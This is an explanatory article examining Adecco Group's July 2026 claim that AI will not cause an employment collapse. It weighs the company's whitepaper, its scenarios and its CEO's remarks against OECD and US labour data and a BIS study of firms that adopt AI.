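# Adecco Group's July 2026 claim that AI will not cause an employment collapse

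## Background: Adecco and the dispute over AI and jobs in mid-2026

On 23 July 2026 the Adecco Group, a staffing company in Zurich, published a commissioned whitepaper on artificial intelligence and work, and its chief executive, Denis Machuel, told Reuters that "a job apocalypse is not on the horizon". He added that some companies were using AI as a cover for job cuts that had other causes, such as weak results or restructuring.

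The phrase "employment collapse" comes from Revill's Reuters story, *AI will not trigger employment collapse, staffing company Adecco Group says*. Machuel's word was "apocalypse". Neither term appears in Adecco Group's press release, *AI is redesigning work* (2026).

### The company

A staffing company recruits workers for other employers and often employs them too. For example, if a warehouse needs twenty packers for the weeks before Christmas, the staffing company finds them, puts them on its own payroll and charges the warehouse an hourly rate for each one. The rate is higher than the packer's wage and social charges, and the staffing company earns the difference. In January the warehouse stops ordering packers. Staffing companies also offer permanent placement, where the client hires the person directly, and searches for senior staff. *Largest Staffing Firms in North America* (2023),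 a trade ranking by Staffing Industry Analysts, includes all of these services in its definition of staffing revenue.

According to Adecco Group's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the company had revenue of €23.1 billion that year, more than 100,000 clients and about 34,000 staff of its own, not counting the consultants it hires out. It found permanent jobs for 154,547 people. It also reports two million people on assignment every day, including those at joint ventures. Without joint ventures, Adecco counts 440,962 people in temporary work on a given day, so most of the two million seem to work for businesses it shares with a partner. One of these is FESCO Adecco in China, which began in 2011 with over 100,000 workers.

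Adecco was formed in 1996 through the merger of Adia, which Henri-Ferdinand Lavanchy founded in Lausanne in 1957, and Ecco, which Philippe Foriel-Destezet founded in Lyon in 1964. At the time of the merger, the two firms were placing around 250,000 people in work each day. Adecco has since bought competitors and expanded beyond temporary staffing by acquiring Drake Beam Morin, which helped people change careers, in 2011; General Assembly, which teaches digital skills, in 2018; and the engineering firm AKKA Technologies in 2022. Machuel became chief executive in July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

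The group now has three units. The largest, also called Adecco, handles temporary and permanent placement and brought in €18.5 billion in 2025, about four fifths of group revenue. Akkodis (€3.3 billion) sells engineering and IT consulting; one of its 2025 contracts was to help develop a regional aircraft. LHH (€1.3 billion) recruits, coaches and trains professionals and executives, and helps them find new work when an employer lets them go. The former employer pays for this last service, called outplacement. LHH guided more than half a million people through such job changes in 2025, so the group earns money both when its clients hire and when they cut jobs.

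Reuters calls Adecco the world's largest staffing company, though the ranking depends on the year and the measure. Staffing Industry Analysts' *SIA Ranks Top 100Firms*, based on 2019 revenue, put the Dutch company Randstad first with $24.3 billion (4.9% of a world market of nearly $500 billion) and Adecco second with $23.1 billion (4.6%). Machuel therefore sees a great deal of hiring, in some 60 countries, but it is still a sample that leans heavily towards temporary work.

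### Layoffs and AI spending in the first half of 2026

People listened to Adecco's CEO partly because of his position. The Next Web's *Adecco’s CEO says AI is changing jobs, not destroying them* called his reading of the labour market "worth pausing over" for that reason. The timing also drew attention to his claim. By July, US employers were citing AI more often than any other reason for job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026), the monthly tally of a US outplacement firm, attributes 101,743 announced cuts in the first half of the year to AI, about 23% of the total. HR Dive (2026) put the total at 443,604, 40% lower than a year earlier, when the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency had been a leading reason for cuts. The companies that had announced AI-driven layoffs included the payments firm Block, the social media platform Snap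 and the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare.

In May, just after a record quarter, Standard Chartered announced that it would cut more than 15% of its corporate-function roles, about 8,000 jobs, by 2030. The plan "rocked" the sector, according to Norman (2026) in *From mild to wild*, as did the way the bank's chief executive, Bill Winters, talked about it. He told investors in Hong Kong that AI would in some cases replace low-value human capital with financial and investment capital, and then had to apologise to his staff on LinkedIn. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, asked Standard Chartered whether it was using AI as a pretext for layoffs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026). Two months later, Machuel voiced the same suspicion about companies in general.

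Microsoft followed on 6 July with 4,800 cuts, 2.1% of its workforce, but AI's role in them is less clear. Amy Coleman, the head of personnel, wrote in a memo to employees that "the roles eliminated today are not being replaced by AI", and in the next sentence that AI was changing how work gets done. A third of the cuts fell on the games division Xbox, whose chief executive told staff that "our business today is not healthy", as ABC News' *Microsoft is laying off 4,800 workers* (2026) reported. Reuters' *Microsoft joins AI-driven tech layoff wave with 4,800 job cuts* (2026) reported that Big Tech's spending on AI was on course to pass $700 billion in 2026, and quoted the view that Microsoft had been shrinking its workforce to pay for AI.

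If that view is right, people can lose their jobs because of AI even when AI does none of their work. A company may lay off a programmer because software now writes the code, or because it needs the money from her salary for data centres. A journalist can fairly attribute either layoff to AI, but software has replaced the programmer only in the first case.

### Terms

AI can take over some of a job's tasks without eliminating the job. An accounts clerk types in invoices, chases late payers and answers the auditor's questions, and a program that reads invoices takes over only the first of these tasks. The European Training Foundation, in *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026), describes AI, like every new technology, as affecting "the task content and structure of jobs". Machuel made a similar point when he told Reuters that AI was more about changing roles and tasks than eliminating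 jobs. The distinction is sound, but automating tasks can still reduce the number of workers a firm needs. If invoices took up a third of each clerk's day, two clerks could now do the work of three, and whether the third stayed would depend on whether the firm found more work for them all.

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. It is high for translators, for example, and low for roofers. High exposure does not necessarily mean job loss, since a translator may lose her clients or may translate twice as many pages for them. Adecco told shareholders that 40% of the world's jobs are exposed to AI-driven change, and said on the same page that AI "is not replacing work".

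Displacement means that people lose work because a machine or program takes over their tasks. It can be large without changing a company's headcount, as Standard Chartered shows. Winters said in November 2026 that the bank had about 100,000 employees, roughly as many as when he joined eleven years earlier, although it had since automated away some 25,000 roles and filled others in their place. His figures don't show how many of the people in the old roles got the new ones. He said the bank was happy to retrain its staff, and that if they left anyway it could attract others.

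Adecco relies on two rates for the 38 mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The employment rate is the share of working-age people who have a job. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people who work or are looking for work) that has no job. A town might have 1,000 working-age people, of whom 700 have jobs, 50 are looking for work and 250 are doing neither because they study, care for relatives or have retired early. Its employment rate is 70%, and its unemployment rate is 50 out of 750, or 6.7%. If 30 of the 50 job seekers stop looking, the unemployment rate drops to 20 out of 720, or 2.8%, though nobody has found a job, and the employment rate stays at 70%.

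### Four meanings of "AI is taking jobs"

People who say AI is taking jobs may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

Dismissals are the most visible form of job loss. Cameron (2026) reported in *AI is coming for bankers* that Barclays announced in October 2026 that it would cut 5,000 jobs, about 5% of its workforce, and that its executives spoke of "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". Because such announcements include a number and a date, newspapers can report them and firms like Challenger can add them up. However, an announced job cut is a plan to have fewer posts, and a company can carry out part of it by not replacing people who leave.

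A firm can also hire fewer people, for example by taking ten graduates instead of thirty. A count of job cuts can miss this change completely, because nobody is dismissed and there may be no announcement. The people who would have got the other twenty jobs will probably never know. Machuel accepts that some of this has happened. According to Corriere del Ticino's *L'intelligenza artificiale non sta provocando un calo della domanda di personale* (2026), he said in November that certain companies had at first sharply reduced their hiring of people without experience, and that several were now correcting course after seeing that they risked cutting themselves off from new talent. He also said he saw no overall fall in demand for staff. A week later, Fortune magazine published a column by Machuel, *Adecco CEO* (2026), which was billed in its summary as offering data on "where AI is already hitting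 hiring".

Workers may also keep their jobs but earn less than they otherwise would, for instance because AI lets less experienced people do the same work. Business leaders do not seem to expect much of the gain to reach wages. In a survey of executives reported in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, about 54% expected AI to displace existing jobs and 24% expected it to create new ones, while nearly 45% expected higher profit margins and only 12% expected higher wages. In one of the four scenarios in Adecco's whitepaper, employment is stable but wages change less and workers move between jobs less, as workers and firms come to depend on a few AI platforms.

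Last, total employment can fall, meaning fewer people work in the economy as a whole, even after counting new jobs. "Employment collapse" refers only to a severe fall of this kind. Adecco's claim can therefore be true even in a year when thousands of bank clerks lose their jobs, graduates cannot find a first job and pay stagnates.

It is still relevant because the four are connected. Employment at the end of a year equals employment at the start, plus everyone who entered work, minus everyone who left through dismissal, resignation or retirement. If dismissals rise far enough, or hiring stays low for long enough, total employment has to fall. The problem would probably appear in hiring or dismissals at particular firms before it appeared in a national rate. Lower pay is the exception, since it can continue indefinitely while everyone stays in work.

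It is unclear how far employment would have to fall before Adecco called it a collapse. The press release gives no number, and Reuters reported none from Machuel. On the web page for its whitepaper, *On the threshold*, Adecco Group wrote that "large-scale displacement has yet to materialize", without giving a figure for "large-scale". The time frame is also unclear. The page covers scenarios for the next decade, while Machuel spoke of the horizon and of "the data we have so far". A drop of two percentage points in the OECD employment rate would mean millions of people out of work, but Adecco's statements in July don't establish whether that would be a collapse or a milder downturn.

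## What Adecco said on 23 July 2026

Adecco made its case in a whitepaper, a press release about the whitepaper, and an interview Machuel gave to Reuters. All three appeared on the same day, and news reports tended to treat them as one statement, but their content differs. In the interview, Machuel accused companies of hiding behind AI, an accusation that Adecco left out of the release. The Reuters story doesn't mention the four labour market scenarios described in the release.

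### The whitepaper and the press release

Adecco commissioned the whitepaper, *On the threshold*, and developed it with Altermind, a small advisory firm with offices in Paris, Munich, London and Luxembourg. Altermind advises chief executives on strategy, mergers, capital markets and policy, and offers help with "high-stakes communication".

In the release, Adecco Group wrote that the paper "draws on deep academic research, institutional data and historic technological transitions", which makes it a synthesis of other people's findings. The employment figures come from the OECD, a finding about firms from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, an institution owned by central banks), and a count of new AI-related jobs from LinkedIn. Adecco places hundreds of thousands of people but cites none of its own placement data in the release. A synthesis can be good evidence if the search for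 unwelcome studies was as thorough as the search for welcome ones, but it doesn't count as another study alongside the ones it cites.

Two months earlier, Adecco Group's *GLOBAL STUDY FINDS WIDENING GAP BETWEEN AI AMBITION AND WORKFORCE READINESS* (2026) had reported new data from a survey of 2,000 executives in 13 countries, who together oversee more than 8.6 million workers. Of the executives, 45% expected AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) in their workflows within a year, compared with 30% of workers. Only 36% of executives said their talent strategy clearly showed that AI would create opportunities for workers. The survey measures opinions rather than jobs.

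The July release is more about "corporate inertia" than job losses. Adecco calls this inertia "the actual risk facing the global economy", meaning that companies reorganise work too slowly to gain productivity, protect trust and get value from their spending on AI. An insurer, for instance, might buy a program that drafts replies to claims in seconds but still require the same three signatures on every draft, so customers wait as long as before. Adecco proposes, and wants to sell, "hybrid workforce orchestration", its name for organising work among people, AI agents and robots. Andreas Schaffer of Altermind added that the companies that redesign their workflows best will gain most, regardless of who has the best models or robots.

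### The argument

Taken together, the release and the interview give six premises and a conclusion:

1. Employment in the OECD countries is at or near a record high, and unemployment is near a historic low, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT.
2. In the United States, jobs exposed to AI make up a stable share of employment, according to an analysis from June 2026.
3. Firms that adopt AI become more productive without replacing workers in the short term, as a BIS study suggests.
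4. Few firms have integrated AI into their main processes at scale.
5. AI is changing tasks faster than it is eliminating jobs.
6. Steam, electricity, information technology and the internet transformed work without causing mass job destruction.

Conclusion: AI will probably follow the same pattern, and will in the end expand employment and raise real wages (wages after allowing for inflation).

Adecco is inconsistent about some of the evidence for these premises. Employment is "near record highs" in the summary at the top of the release and "at record highs" further down. The share of US firms using AI at scale is 18% in the summary but below one in ten in the text. Adecco claims 1.9 million new AI-related jobs but cites an article whose title gives 1.3 million. These discrepancies suggest that nobody checked the summary against the text, but they don't overturn any of the premises.

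High employment and a stable share of jobs exposed to AI are stronger evidence together than either is alone. The share would also stay stable in a collapse that hit exposed and unexposed jobs equally hard, but a record employment rate rules that out. Employment could stay high despite heavy losses among, say, translators and programmers if other occupations grew enough to offset them, but the stable share is evidence against that, at least in the United States.

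The claim that AI changes tasks much faster than it eliminates jobs does not rule out large job losses, because it gives neither speed. It would be true of a bank that used AI to change every clerk's tasks and eliminate a tenth of the clerks' jobs within a year.

Machuel gave an example from Adecco on *Is the Jobpocalypse Real?*, a podcast by the consulting firm Bain. A recruiter might once have made 100 calls to sound out candidates. Now AI agents contact and screen the candidates first, and the recruiter calls the ten who are left. Machuel said Adecco would "do more with the same number of people", because its markets are fragmented and a more efficient firm can expand its market share. This is a reasonable plan for one company, but market share comes from competitors, who then have less work for their own recruiters. Unless better recruiting leads clients to buy more of it overall, Adecco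 could keep every recruiter while the industry lost some.

Low adoption is the hardest premise to interpret because it can support either side. Suppose a town has 100 supermarkets, eight have installed self-checkouts, and the number of cashiers hasn't changed. This could mean that self-checkouts don't eliminate jobs, or that it is too early to tell because the other 92 shops haven't tried them. The more Adecco relies on low adoption, the less it can infer from today's employment rate about an economy with high adoption. In the release, Adecco presents low adoption as an opportunity, "leaving significant room for further workforce transformation". It also urges companies to overcome their inertia, which would remove one possible reason employment has held up so far.

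The first five premises describe conditions up to mid-2026. Only the comparison with steam and electricity gives a reason to expect the same later, so the forecast depends mostly on history. Machuel made this argument at more length on the podcast. He said that every general-purpose technology (one that spreads through most of the economy and changes how work is done) had "over time" created at least as many jobs as it destroyed. He saw no reason why AI should be different, even though it was accelerating at a speed nobody had seen before.

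"Over time" in the podcast and "ultimately" in the release are important qualifications. If employment fell steeply for eight years and then rose past its old level, AI would have followed the pattern Adecco describes, even though most people would call those eight years a collapse.

### The four scenarios

The whitepaper also describes four scenarios for the next decade, one of which is close to this case of a fall followed by a recovery.

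In the Flourishing Economy, AI raises productivity, employers create jobs, and workers keep learning new skills. Adecco's short description doesn't mention pay, but its general forecast of rising real wages fits this scenario best. An accounts clerk who no longer types in invoices would learn to check the AI's output or move to a growing firm.

Under Capital Rules, automation outpaces the economy's ability to adapt, and machines and software displace routine work "before new opportunities rebuild labor demand". The same clerk loses her job before the one that might have replaced it exists. The release doesn't give the length of this gap or discuss wages, which would probably come under pressure as more people competed for fewer jobs.

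In the Walled Garden, employment stays stable, but dependence on a few AI platforms holds back pay and mobility. For example, a designer who has spent five years mastering one company's system may keep her job, but she can't easily get a raise by threatening to leave if her skills count for little elsewhere.

In the Deus Ex Machina scenario, highly autonomous AI and robots replace labour at scale. Adecco calls this the most disruptive scenario and the "least consistent with current evidence". It again doesn't describe what would happen to pay.

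Adecco calls all four scenarios in its whitepaper plausible. In one, machines replace labour on a large scale, and in another, job losses come well before new jobs. The claim that AI will not cause an employment collapse doesn't follow from the whitepaper unless Adecco has some further reason to dismiss those two scenarios.

Adecco cites the current evidence as its reason, but "least consistent" only ranks the four scenarios. The release gives no probabilities, so if the four cover every possibility, the least likely could have a probability anywhere from almost zero to nearly 25%.

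How much the evidence can tell us also depends on what each scenario implies for 2026. Suppose someone initially gives Deus Ex Machina a 10% chance and is sure that employment would be high in 2026 under the other three scenarios. If she expects mass substitution to begin only around 2030, she might give high employment in 2026 a 90% chance under Deus Ex Machina too. Seeing high employment should then lower her estimate from 10% to about 9%. If she had instead expected substitution to be well under way by now, and gave high employment only a 20% chance in that scenario, her estimate should fall to about 2%. (These numbers are only illustrations.) The release doesn't indicate when in the decade the robots would arrive, so it is hard to know how reassuring the employment rate is.

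People usually write scenarios because they can't tell which future will come. The World Economic Forum, for instance, introduced its four futures for jobs in 2030 by pointing to uncertainty about how fast, and in what direction, AI will advance. Planners then look for steps that would help in several futures. Adecco thinks one step would work in all four of its scenarios, which is to help organisations redesign and orchestrate work among people, AI agents and machines. This makes sense in the first three, but less in Deus Ex Machina, where far fewer people would be working.

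### The charge that companies use AI as a cover

Machuel's accusation that other employers use AI as a cover is separate from his forecast. In Revill's report, he does not name these employers or say how many there are. The report mentions Microsoft, HSBC, Amazon and Standard Chartered in the sentence just before the accusation, but nothing in it shows that he was accusing them.

The claim about "some companies" is also modest, since two would make it true. The Next Web called it a "quieter accusation" within his remarks.

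On the Bain podcast, Machuel said that Adecco's outplacement business asks people who have lost their jobs why they lost them, and that "a few months ago" only 1.4% of those in layoff plans answered that AI had replaced them. He saw "a total disconnect" between this figure and the way chief executives talk. Investors, he said, would rather hear that a company is cutting jobs because of AI than that it is adjusting its workforce to the ups and downs of the economy, as it always has. He added that the enormous investment in AI and data centres needs a promise of enormous productivity to justify it, and that people therefore imagine workplaces with hardly anyone in them.

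The figure covers a narrow question. An employee may not know why her employer chose to cut her job. She would also have no reason to answer "replaced by AI" if the company had cut her job to pay for data centres, or if three colleagues with better software now shared her work. Machuel did not say how many people were asked or which countries they worked in.

Machuel said on the same podcast that talk about AI had "to some extent" slowed permanent recruitment, along with general uncertainty in the world. If so, some people are missing out on jobs because employers expect AI to do the work, even if it never does.

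If Machuel is right that companies are using AI as an excuse for job cuts, then the cuts attributed to AI would be poor evidence that AI is replacing people, which answers one objection to his forecast. But that would not be evidence about later years, because a company that falsely blames AI in 2026 may have software in 2029 that can do the work.

### How strong the claim is

The firmest wording in the July coverage came from journalists. Revill opened the Reuters story by writing that AI "will not trigger a collapse in employment", and that an Adecco study "showed" this. The same Reuters text appeared elsewhere as Allwork.Space's *AI Job Apocalypse Is Not Coming, Adecco Study Says* (2026). Colliander (2026), in *Bemanningsjätten sågar AI-paniken*, told readers of the Swedish business site Realtid that AI would not set off any collapse in the labour market, and that Adecco "slår fast" (firmly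 establishes) this in a new study. Adecco's own wording on the day was more careful. The statements differ in what would prove them wrong:

| Wording | Where it appeared | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| "will not trigger a collapse in employment" | Revill, opening sentence | A collapse caused by AI, at any time |
| "not on the horizon" | Machuel, quoted by Revill | A collapse in the near future |
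| "likely to follow the pattern of prior general-purpose technologies" | Adecco Group, press release | Good reason to expect lower employment in the long run |
| "no evidence we will have a different scenario" | Machuel, quoted by Revill | Evidence already available that AI differs from earlier technologies |
| "least consistent with current evidence" | Adecco Group, press release | Another of the four scenarios fitting today's data worse |
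| "has yet to materialize" | Adecco Group, web page for the whitepaper | Large-scale displacement that has already happened |

The material Adecco cites could support the last of these fairly well. If large-scale displacement had already happened across the rich countries, and the people affected had not found other work, the employment rate would probably reflect it. The ranking of the scenarios also has some support, because highly autonomous machines are very unlikely to have replaced labour at scale when so few firms use AI at scale.

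"Not on the horizon" is harder to judge without a time frame. High employment and slow adoption make a collapse within months unlikely, but they are weak evidence about the end of the decade, which the scenarios cover. The release's "likely" depends on how closely AI resembles steam and electricity, which employment figures from 2026 can't settle. "Will not" is stronger than anything in the material, since it would require Adecco to rule out a scenario it calls plausible.

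Machuel qualified his remark about evidence with "the data we have so far". The Next Web similarly wrote that his case rests "less on optimism than on a shortage of evidence" of catastrophe. A shortage of evidence is more informative when people have looked where the evidence would appear first, which for AI is probably in hiring and in the most exposed occupations.

He was less careful on the Bain podcast, where he called the job apocalypse "an absolute nonsense". Sarah Elk, one of the hosts, agreed that the evidence for it was missing, but added "at least not yet".

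Adecco wrote in the release that entry-level and routine knowledge work "faces the greatest change", but Machuel was franker in the interview, telling Reuters that some entry-level jobs were disappearing. Colliander gave this its own heading, which described entry-level jobs as the exception. The exception is awkward for a forecast based on the lack of warning signs, because a fall in entry-level hiring would be one of them.

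## What employment and unemployment rates can show

Adecco begins its case with the 38 OECD countries' employment rate of 72.1%, which it called a record high, and their unemployment rate of 4.9%, which it called near a historic low. Both figures appear in the OECD's yearly *Employment Outlook* (2026), which gives the employment rate for January to March 2026 and the unemployment rate for May.

### The OECD figures

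The OECD averaged the two rates differently. For employment, it took a simple average of the rates in its 38 countries, so Iceland counts as much as the United States. For unemployment, it weighted each country by the size of its labour force. The United States has about 164 million of the OECD's 670 million workers, roughly a quarter, but only a thirty-eighth of the weight in Adecco's 72.1% employment rate. If the US employment rate fell by three percentage points, Adecco's figure would drop by less than a tenth of a point.

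The OECD also calculates an employment rate that takes account of countries' size, which is a better test of Adecco's claim than the simple average. *Le taux d'emploi et d'activité à des niveaux records* (Le journal de l'économie Malienne, 2026), which summarizes the OECD's October release, puts this rate at a record 70.4% in the second quarter of 2026. Adecco was therefore right about the record, but by a small margin. The rate stayed between 70.2% and 70.4% in every quarter from mid-2024 to the autumn of 2025, according to the series that the St. Louis Federal Reserve republishes as FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026). The simple average has been flat too. A year before Adecco's whitepaper, the OECD (2025) reported the same 72.1% and called it the highest level since at least 2005.

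Unemployment was 4.9% in July, the month of Adecco's statement, according to the OECD. allAfrica's *Le taux de chômage stable à 5.0 % en septembre 2026* (2026) reported a rate of 5.0% for September, or 35.2 million people. The record low is 4.8%, from June 2023, so "near historic lows" is a fair description.

Adecco did not mention that the OECD also saw "new signs of weakening". Unemployment was rising in about two thirds of member countries, and the median national rate rose from 5.4% to 5.7% in a year. By July, the OECD had cut its forecast for total employment growth in 2026 from 0.7% to 0.3%. Unemployment has continued to rise in Europe. Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026) shows that the October rate was up from 6.3% a year earlier, with about half a million more people unemployed. Italy's rate rose from 5.7% to 6.5%.

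This is a slowdown with many possible causes besides AI, including an energy shock and a war in the Middle East. Unemployment has risen most noticeably among young people entering work, but the OECD thought language models had so far played a limited role even for them.

### What the rates rule out, and what they can hide

One percentage point of the size-weighted employment rate is roughly nine million people. If the rich countries had lost 5% of their jobs by mid-2026, and nobody had found other work, the rate would have dropped from 70.4% to about 67%. It did not fall by anything close to that. The figures therefore rule out a large, general loss of jobs by that date, whether from AI or anything else, and support Adecco on this point.

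Employment and unemployment rates can't show how many jobs AI has eliminated, because the employment rate is a net figure and other factors have been raising it. About two thirds of its rise between early 2024 and early 2026 came from people aged 55 to 64, who have been working in growing numbers for two decades. European firms have also been hoarding labour, which means keeping staff when business is weak for fear of not being able to rehire them. The OECD found that hoarding had declined but was still above its pre-pandemic level in two thirds of the EU countries it studied. AI also creates jobs while companies build the infrastructure for it.

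Heavy job losses in a small group are also easy to miss in these rates. In a hypothetical country with a million people of working age, 721,000 have jobs and 37,150 are looking for one, which gives the same employment rate (72.1%) and unemployment rate (4.9%) as Adecco's figures. Translators, copywriters and call-centre staff together make up 2% of all workers, or 14,420 people. If AI eliminates 15% of their jobs and none of the 2,163 people affected finds other work, total employment falls by only 0.3%, and the employment rate goes from 72.1% to about 71.9%.

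The effect on unemployment depends on what the 2,163 people do next. If they all look for work, the unemployment rate rises from 4.9% to 5.2%. If they all stop looking, it stays at 4.9%. An economist who saw only the national rates would notice a small dip in employment but have no reason to attribute it to AI, because a mild winter or a weak export market could cause a dip of the same size. If most of the 2,163 found worse-paid jobs within a few months, the dip would be too small for her to notice.

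Employment figures also miss some losses because of how employment is defined. The US household survey counts anyone who did any paid work in the survey week as employed, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026), the October report of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). A copywriter who loses a full-time job and writes one paid product description that week still counts as employed. BLS publishes other figures that include some of these people. In October, 4.8 million Americans worked part time because they couldn't get full-time hours, 339,000 more than in September. Another 6.0 million wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed because they hadn't looked in the past four weeks or couldn't start work.

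The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) objected to the use of these rates on similar grounds. In TUAC's *Employment Outlook 2026 low unemployment masks deepening challenges for workers* (2026), its general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, argued that low unemployment "means little in itself" if too many jobs are insecure or underpaid. This is slightly overstated, since whether people have work still matters a great deal, but her argument is a good reason not to treat 4.9% as a measure of how workers are doing.

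### The United States in November 2026

The US jobs report of 4 December looks contradictory. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, although analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000; the unemployment rate also fell, from 4.1% to 4.0% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

The payroll count and the unemployment rate come from different surveys. BLS bases the payroll count on records from about 119,000 businesses and public agencies. The unemployment rate comes from interviews with about 60,000 households, which also cover farm workers and many of the self-employed. A designer who leaves an agency to freelance drops out of the payroll count but still counts as employed in the household survey.

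In November, though, the surveys more or less agreed that employment was flat. The number of unemployed people fell from 7.1 million to 6.9 million, and the labour force shrank by a similar amount, about 178,000. The share of the population with a job stayed at 59.3%, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). (This share is much lower than the OECD's because it covers everyone over 16, including pensioners.) Unemployment fell because fewer people were in the labour force, not because more people had found work.

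None of these monthly changes is large enough to mean much. BLS treats a change in payrolls as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000, and a change in household employment only if it is at least about 650,000. It also revises the payroll figures as more employers reply. It first reported 29,000 new jobs for September, and has since revised that to 60,000 and then to 3,000.

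The longer trend is more informative. Unemployment was 4.4% in December 2025, according to BLS, and fell to 4.0% over the next eleven months, during a year in which the labour force shrank by a million. Some of that million may be a statistical artefact, since BLS updates its population estimates every January. But the labour force is also shrinking because baby boomers are retiring and the Trump administration has restricted immigration. The economy therefore needs fewer new jobs each month to keep unemployment steady, as WBHM's *The U.S. added just 64,000 jobs in November* explained a year earlier. This makes a 4.0% unemployment rate weaker evidence of demand for workers than it would have been when the labour force was growing.

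Economists disagreed sharply about the November report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that employers can't find people to add because almost everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called it "shockingly weak". Employers who are desperate for staff usually offer more money, so pay is a reasonable way to choose between the two views. It fits Long's better, because hourly wages rose by 3.0% over the year, down from 3.5% a year before, while prices rose by 3.7%.

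She described the country as stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation. Imagine two firms with 1,000 employees each. At one, ten people leave and ten join every month, while at the other, two leave and two join. Their payroll figures are identical at the end of the year, but the first has had 120 openings and the second 24. In an economy like the second firm, people with jobs are fairly safe, but those who need one, because they have just graduated, moved or been ill, can search for a long time. CME Group (2026) used the same phrase in August, after July's announced job cuts were the lowest in two years.

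Hiring would be low if firms were using AI to avoid replacing people who leave, but also if they were worried about borrowing costs. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to interest rates and inflation. Andrew Husby, an economist at BNP Paribas, described a "new normal" in which job growth is slow and productivity growth "takes up more of the slack". AI could be part of that productivity growth, but the jobs report doesn't include employers' reasons for not hiring.

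The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, published in December 2026, draws on surveys that asked firms about AI's effect on their headcount. Few firms in the 14 countries covered said that AI had played a major role in reducing it. This supports Adecco's claim, though a firm that stopped hiring might not count that as a reduction.

### Lower pay without job losses

Employment rates can't test Adecco's forecast that AI will raise real wages. One relevant figure is the labour share, which is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. Gross domestic income is all income earned in a country from producing goods and services, including profits and rents. The US labour share has drifted down since about 2000.

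Employees' share of total income can fall even when everyone keeps their job and gets a raise. Suppose an economy's total income is $100 billion in one year, and employees receive $51 billion of it. The next year, total income is $106 billion, and the same employees receive $52.6 billion. Their pay has risen by about 3%, but their share has fallen from 51% to 49.6%. If prices have risen by 3.7%, they can also buy slightly less than before.

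The US labour share began to decline more than twenty years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started the decline, but it could speed it up. If software lets the same staff produce more, and the firm doesn't raise their pay to match, the extra income goes to its owners. The OECD found that the sectors most central to AI adoption had lifted US productivity. But the labour share falls whenever total income grows faster than total pay, whatever the cause. This can happen during inflation, when companies raise prices quickly and wages only once a year, or in a weak job market, where asking for a raise feels risky. To attribute part of the fall to AI, economists would need to show, for example, that the share dropped further in industries that use AI heavily than in otherwise similar ones.

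Between early 2025 and early 2026, however, labour costs per unit of output rose faster than profits per unit in most OECD countries, so income was, if anything, shifting from owners to workers. Real wages were growing in nearly all OECD countries, by 2.2% on average. In a third of them, real wages were still below their level of early 2021, before the inflation that followed the pandemic, but that loss also began before ChatGPT came out.

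### What a collapse would look like, and when

In an employment collapse, the employment rate would fall in many countries at once and keep falling. US payrolls would shrink by far more than 122,000 a month for many months in a row. The number of Americans out of work for 27 weeks or longer, which was 2.0 million in October, would climb. Unemployment would probably rise steeply too, at least until people gave up looking for work.

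A gradual collapse would be hard to recognise at first. Suppose the invented country above lost another 0.3% of its jobs every quarter. After one quarter its employment rate would be 71.9%, which could be a blip. The rate would be 71.2% after a year and 70.4% after two years, when the decline would be hard to dismiss. Even a slow collapse would therefore show up in the rate, perhaps a year after it began.

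Publication adds to the delay. US figures come out within a few weeks, but BLS revises each month's payroll number twice and then corrects the whole series once a year against tax records. It also estimates the contribution of businesses that have just opened or closed using a model based on past patterns, which is likely to be least accurate when the economy departs from them. The OECD takes longer to publish: its employment rate for April to June 2026 came out in mid-October, and on the same schedule the rate for the last quarter of 2026 will appear around April 2027. Adecco's 72.1% is for January to March, which ended almost four months before the whitepaper came out.

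## Studies of firms and occupations that use AI

Economists can estimate AI's effect on employment better by comparing firms that use it with firms that don't, or more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, than by looking at national employment rates. Adecco cites one study of each kind: the BIS paper on European firms and the June 2026 US analysis, which it doesn't name.

### The BIS study

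In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) linked answers from the European Investment Bank's yearly investment survey to the firms' accounts. The survey covers about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the United States, all outside finance. The researchers counted a firm as an adopter if it used big data analytics and AI in its operations.

The main difficulty in such a study is that better firms are more likely to adopt AI. If a well-run machine maker adopts it and then grows faster than a badly run rival, good management might have made it grow faster anyway. Simply comparing the two firms could therefore overstate the effect of AI.

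To get around this, the study matched each European firm with US firms in the same sector that were similar in size, investment, innovation, management practices and outside finance. The share of those US firms that used AI became the European firm's score, which economists call an instrumental variable. A German machine maker might score 50%, for example, and a Portuguese furniture maker 20%. The German managers have no influence over what US machine makers do, so the score should reflect how useful AI is to that type of firm rather than how good this particular firm is. If firms with high scores use more AI and are also more productive, the study attributes the extra productivity to AI.

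By this method, AI raised output per worker by 4% on average and had no negative effect on employment. The paper attributes the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment and software. Workers at firms that adopted AI also earned more. Most of the productivity gain went to medium and large firms, and the gain was larger at firms that also invested in software, data and training.

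Adecco reported the finding fairly. The abstract of *AI adoption, productivity and employment* calls the longer-term effects uncertain, and Adecco limited its claim to the short term.

However, the method works only if US adoption rates are linked to European firms' performance through AI and nothing else. Machine makers on both continents, for example, may have bought AI because demand for machines was strong, and adjusting for sector and year solves only part of that problem. The scores are also probably rough, because 800 US firms provide the comparisons for 12,000 European ones.

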